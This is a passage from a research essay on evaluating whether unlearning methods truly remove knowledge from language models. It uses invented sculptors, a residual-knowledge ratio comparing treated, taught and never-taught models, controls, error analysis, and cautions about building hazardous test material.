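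Experimenters need controls to distinguish removal from damage. If the method ablates a direction, they should repeat the ablation with random directions chosen to remove an equally large part of the activations, because an ordinary random direction usually removes less. If the method changes the weights, the control is to unlearn 400 unrelated invented facts. If the control lowers accuracy on the sculptors as much as the real removal does, the removal isn't specific to the sculptors.

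The test also needs questions on nearby topics that the models should still answer, which could include the 400 other sculptors, real sculptors and the four cities. Some should require a written answer. Wang and colleagues check 30 neighboring facts for each target, and Ataee and Triantafillou use nearby text to detect changes inside the model that spread beyond the target.

Finally, the experimenter should apply the removal to the never-taught model. That model never learned the target cities, so any change in its score is a side effect. If the removal lowers its accuracy with three cues from 45% to 35%, the removal has made the model worse at using evidence, and 35% is the fairer baseline for the taught model after removal.

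### The residual-knowledge ratio

To separate what the treated model has kept from what the cues supply, the experimenter can calculate, for each number of cues $k$,

$$R(k) = \frac{\text{treated}(k) - \text{never taught}(k)}{\text{taught}(k) - \text{never taught}(k)}$$

where each term is a model's accuracy. A value of 0 means that the treated model does no better than one that never learned the cities, and a value of 1 means that the removal has made no difference. The table works through three invented cases.

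| Prompt | Never taught | Treated | Taught | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cues | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Three cues, knowledge returns | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Three cues, knowledge stays gone | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

In both cases with three cues, the treated model does much better than it did without cues. In the last row, its accuracy rises from 0.27 to 0.47. But the never-taught model's accuracy also rises by 20 points, from 0.25 to 0.45, so the improvement came from the cues. Image models can also improve without stored knowledge of the target. *RUB* (2025) reports that altering the images raised a retrained model's accuracy on the forget set from 93.78% to 99.98%.

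Sun and colleagues published the accuracies required to use the formula, although their questions vary in type, not in the number of cues. The next table applies the formula to three of their experiments, in which they tried to remove knowledge of five of the 60 people. R2MU acts on activations associated with reasoning, while MMUN-Lang changes only the parameters most important for processing language.

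| Model and method | Forgotten people, direct questions | Forgotten people, combined clues | Kept people, direct questions | Kept people, combined clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, R2MU | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, MMUN-Lang | 0.39 | 1.10 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MMUN-Lang | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.91 |

In the first row, R2MU disrupted direct questions about everyone, so the removal wasn't selective. The ratio for the people the model was meant to forget is 0.01 on direct questions and 0.64 on clues, and the ratios for the people it was meant to keep are almost the same. Without that comparison, the row would look like a removal that combined clues can undo.

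The 4B model is better evidence against removal. The method affected direct questions about forgotten people much more than those about kept people, but it had no visible effect on questions that combined clues. In the 8B model, the same method lowered the forgotten people's ratios on both kinds of question, while the kept people's ratio on clues stayed at 0.91. The clues didn't restore the knowledge in this model, though it also did a good deal worse on direct questions about kept people. Each clue ratio for the forgotten people is based on only about 45 questions, so it is uncertain by 0.3 to 0.4 either way. Even so, the difference between 1.10 in the 4B model and 0.11 in the 8B model is too large to plausibly be chance.

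A negative ratio isn't necessarily better than zero. If the treated model picks the right city only 5% of the time when guessing would give 25%, it may be avoiding the right answer, which it can do only if it still has information about that answer. Or it may be giving replies that name no city, so the experimenter should count unusable replies separately.

Other researchers use "residual knowledge" for different quantities. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) compare how well unlearned and retrained image models recognize slightly altered copies of forgotten images. They show that in high-dimensional settings the two models inevitably disagree on some altered images, even when they meet a statistical standard of similarity. A single prompt on which the treated model beats the never-taught model is therefore weak evidence that knowledge remains, so it is better to average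 over many prompts.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, use the term for information about whether a text belongs to the forget set that is present in a model's activations both before and after unlearning. Activations might still separate forget-set texts from other texts by subject after the model has lost the facts, so this measure can't replace a comparison of answers.

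### What each premise predicts

If premise 1 is true and any of several cues is enough, the taught model should do much better than the never-taught model when the question leaves out the sculptor's name and gives only one detail, whichever detail that is. If the taught model needs two or more details, they aren't redundant for that model.

The experimenter decides whether Premise 2 holds by choosing the text used to fit the removal. The experiment can measure how much this choice matters. If narrow coverage is the problem, $R$ should be near zero on the cues used for fitting and higher on the held-out cues, but near zero on all cues when the removal is fitted on all of them. If $R$ stays high even then, a better forget set won't solve the problem.

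Under premise 3, other cues reach the output by routes that the removal does not affect. The ratio should therefore be high when the prompt contains a single cue that was not used to find the removed direction. A ratio near zero would be evidence against the premise, provided the model can still name the other sculptors' cities.

Premise 4 requires the treated model to use the information that remains after removal. If the ratio is low on unseen cues, the experimenter can train a classifier to predict the city from the activations. If the classifier succeeds on the treated model but not on the never-taught one, and $R$ stays near zero at every cue count, the information remains but the treated model does not use it, so Premise 4 is false.

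How $R$ changes with the number of cues gives only limited information. The table shows the average $R$ over all combinations with the same number of cues, for four hypothetical models. In each model, $R$ is 0.03 for a combination that fails to restore the answer and 0.70 for one that succeeds.

| What the removal left open | 0 cues | 1 cue | 2 cues | 3 cues | 4 cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No route | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
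| A route from every cue | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A route from one particular cue | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| A route that needs one particular pair | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.70 |

In the third model, only one cue has any effect. The average $R$ still rises steadily with the number of cues, because a larger set is more likely to include that one. Separate results for each combination would show this, because $R$ would be 0.70 whenever that cue was present and 0.03 whenever it was absent. If weak cues add up instead, $R$ should rise when the experimenter adds any of them to any combination.

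### Sampling error and unstable ratios

With 400 questions and an accuracy of 50%, the sampling error is about 5 percentage points either way:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{400}} \approx 0.049$$

The error in $R$ is larger because it combines the errors of three scores and then divides by the gap between the taught and never-taught models. If $\sigma$ is the standard error of each score, and the errors are independent, the margin is roughly

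$$\frac{1.96\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{treated}}^2 + R^2\,\sigma_{\text{taught}}^2 + (1-R)^2\,\sigma_{\text{never}}^2}}{\text{taught} - \text{never taught}}$$

For the invented cases above, this gives 0.03 ± 0.09 with no cues, and 0.70 ± 0.09 or 0.04 ± 0.14 with three. The experiment could easily distinguish 0.70 from 0.04, but not 0.04 from 0.15. Giving the models the same questions should reduce the error somewhat, since a question that is hard for one is often hard for the others.

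The ratio becomes unstable when the cues alone are almost enough to answer the question. Suppose with four strong cues the never-taught model scores 0.90, the treated model 0.93 and the taught model 0.95. Then $R$ is 0.60, but the margin of error is about 0.6 either way, so the result is compatible with both complete removal and no removal. If the question leaves out Marrowby's name and the prompt has no cues, all three models can only guess, and $R$ has no meaning. In both cases the experimenter should report the three accuracies without a ratio.

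Adding questions reduces the margin of error slowly. When the gap is 0.20 and the scores are near 50%, 400 questions give a margin of about 0.35 for a ratio near zero. Reducing that margin to 0.10 would take about 4,800 questions. The questions should be about different sculptors, because ten questions about Marrowby's city are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

Training is also partly random, so two never-taught models can differ even if they read the same text. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) therefore treats the ideal reference as a distribution of retrained models. If accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, testing one model on more questions won't remove that variation, but averaging five models would lower the standard error of the mean accuracy to about 1.3 points. The taught and treated models need repeated runs for the same reason.

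With 16 combinations and three types of cue, there are 48 comparisons for each removal method, and two or three of them would probably pass a 5% significance test by chance. The experimenter should therefore choose the main comparison in advance. The best one is between single cues that were used to fit the removal and single cues that weren't, since this tests Premise 3 most directly.

### From sculptors to hazardous subjects

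Knowledge of a few hundred invented sculptors is very different from knowledge of virology. Ataee and Triantafillou adopt a distinction between "untraining", which removes the influence of particular training data, and "unlearning", which removes a broader concept or ability. They place TOFU's invented authors closer to untraining and WMDP under unlearning, and they expect that removing a broad ability requires wider changes to a model. The invented cities are also arbitrary, whereas many facts in biology support one another.

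A failure on the sculptors would therefore be more informative than a success. If a single unseen cue restores a recently learned fact that nothing else implies, we have little reason to trust the method on a subject full of related facts. But if a method passes, the facts about the sculptors may just have been easy to remove. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, facts learned in fine-tuning seemed easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. Training small models from scratch with the sculptors mixed into ordinary text would make the test more realistic, though small models may store facts differently from large ones.

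The experiment can show whether unseen cues get past a particular kind of removal. Even if they do, we can't infer how many such cues exist for a dangerous fact, because the experimenter chose how many cues each sculptor has and taught the model to connect each one to the city.

Running the experiment directly on dangerous facts would require dangerous test material. For each fact, the experimenter would have to write several clues that each imply the answer. Anyone who obtained the list would need only one of them, and the results would show which clues worked best on treated models. A single question about a neighboring topic reveals much less.

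New material is also hard to check. Diamant and colleagues did not have experts review their safe biology questions because it would have taken too much of highly specialized experts' time. Sets of clues to hazardous facts would need a stricter review, since each clue could be harmless alone but harmful combined with the others.

Hazardous test material should therefore come only from existing benchmarks that experts have vetted, such as WMDP. A developer can still use WMDP to check part of what the sculptors suggest. If a removal depends on the form of the questions used to fit it, rewording existing WMDP questions or putting varying amounts of neutral text before them should expose some of that dependence without adding information about the answers. A model trained on filtered data, like those in *Deep Ignorance*, can serve as an approximate reference for a model that was never taught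 the material.
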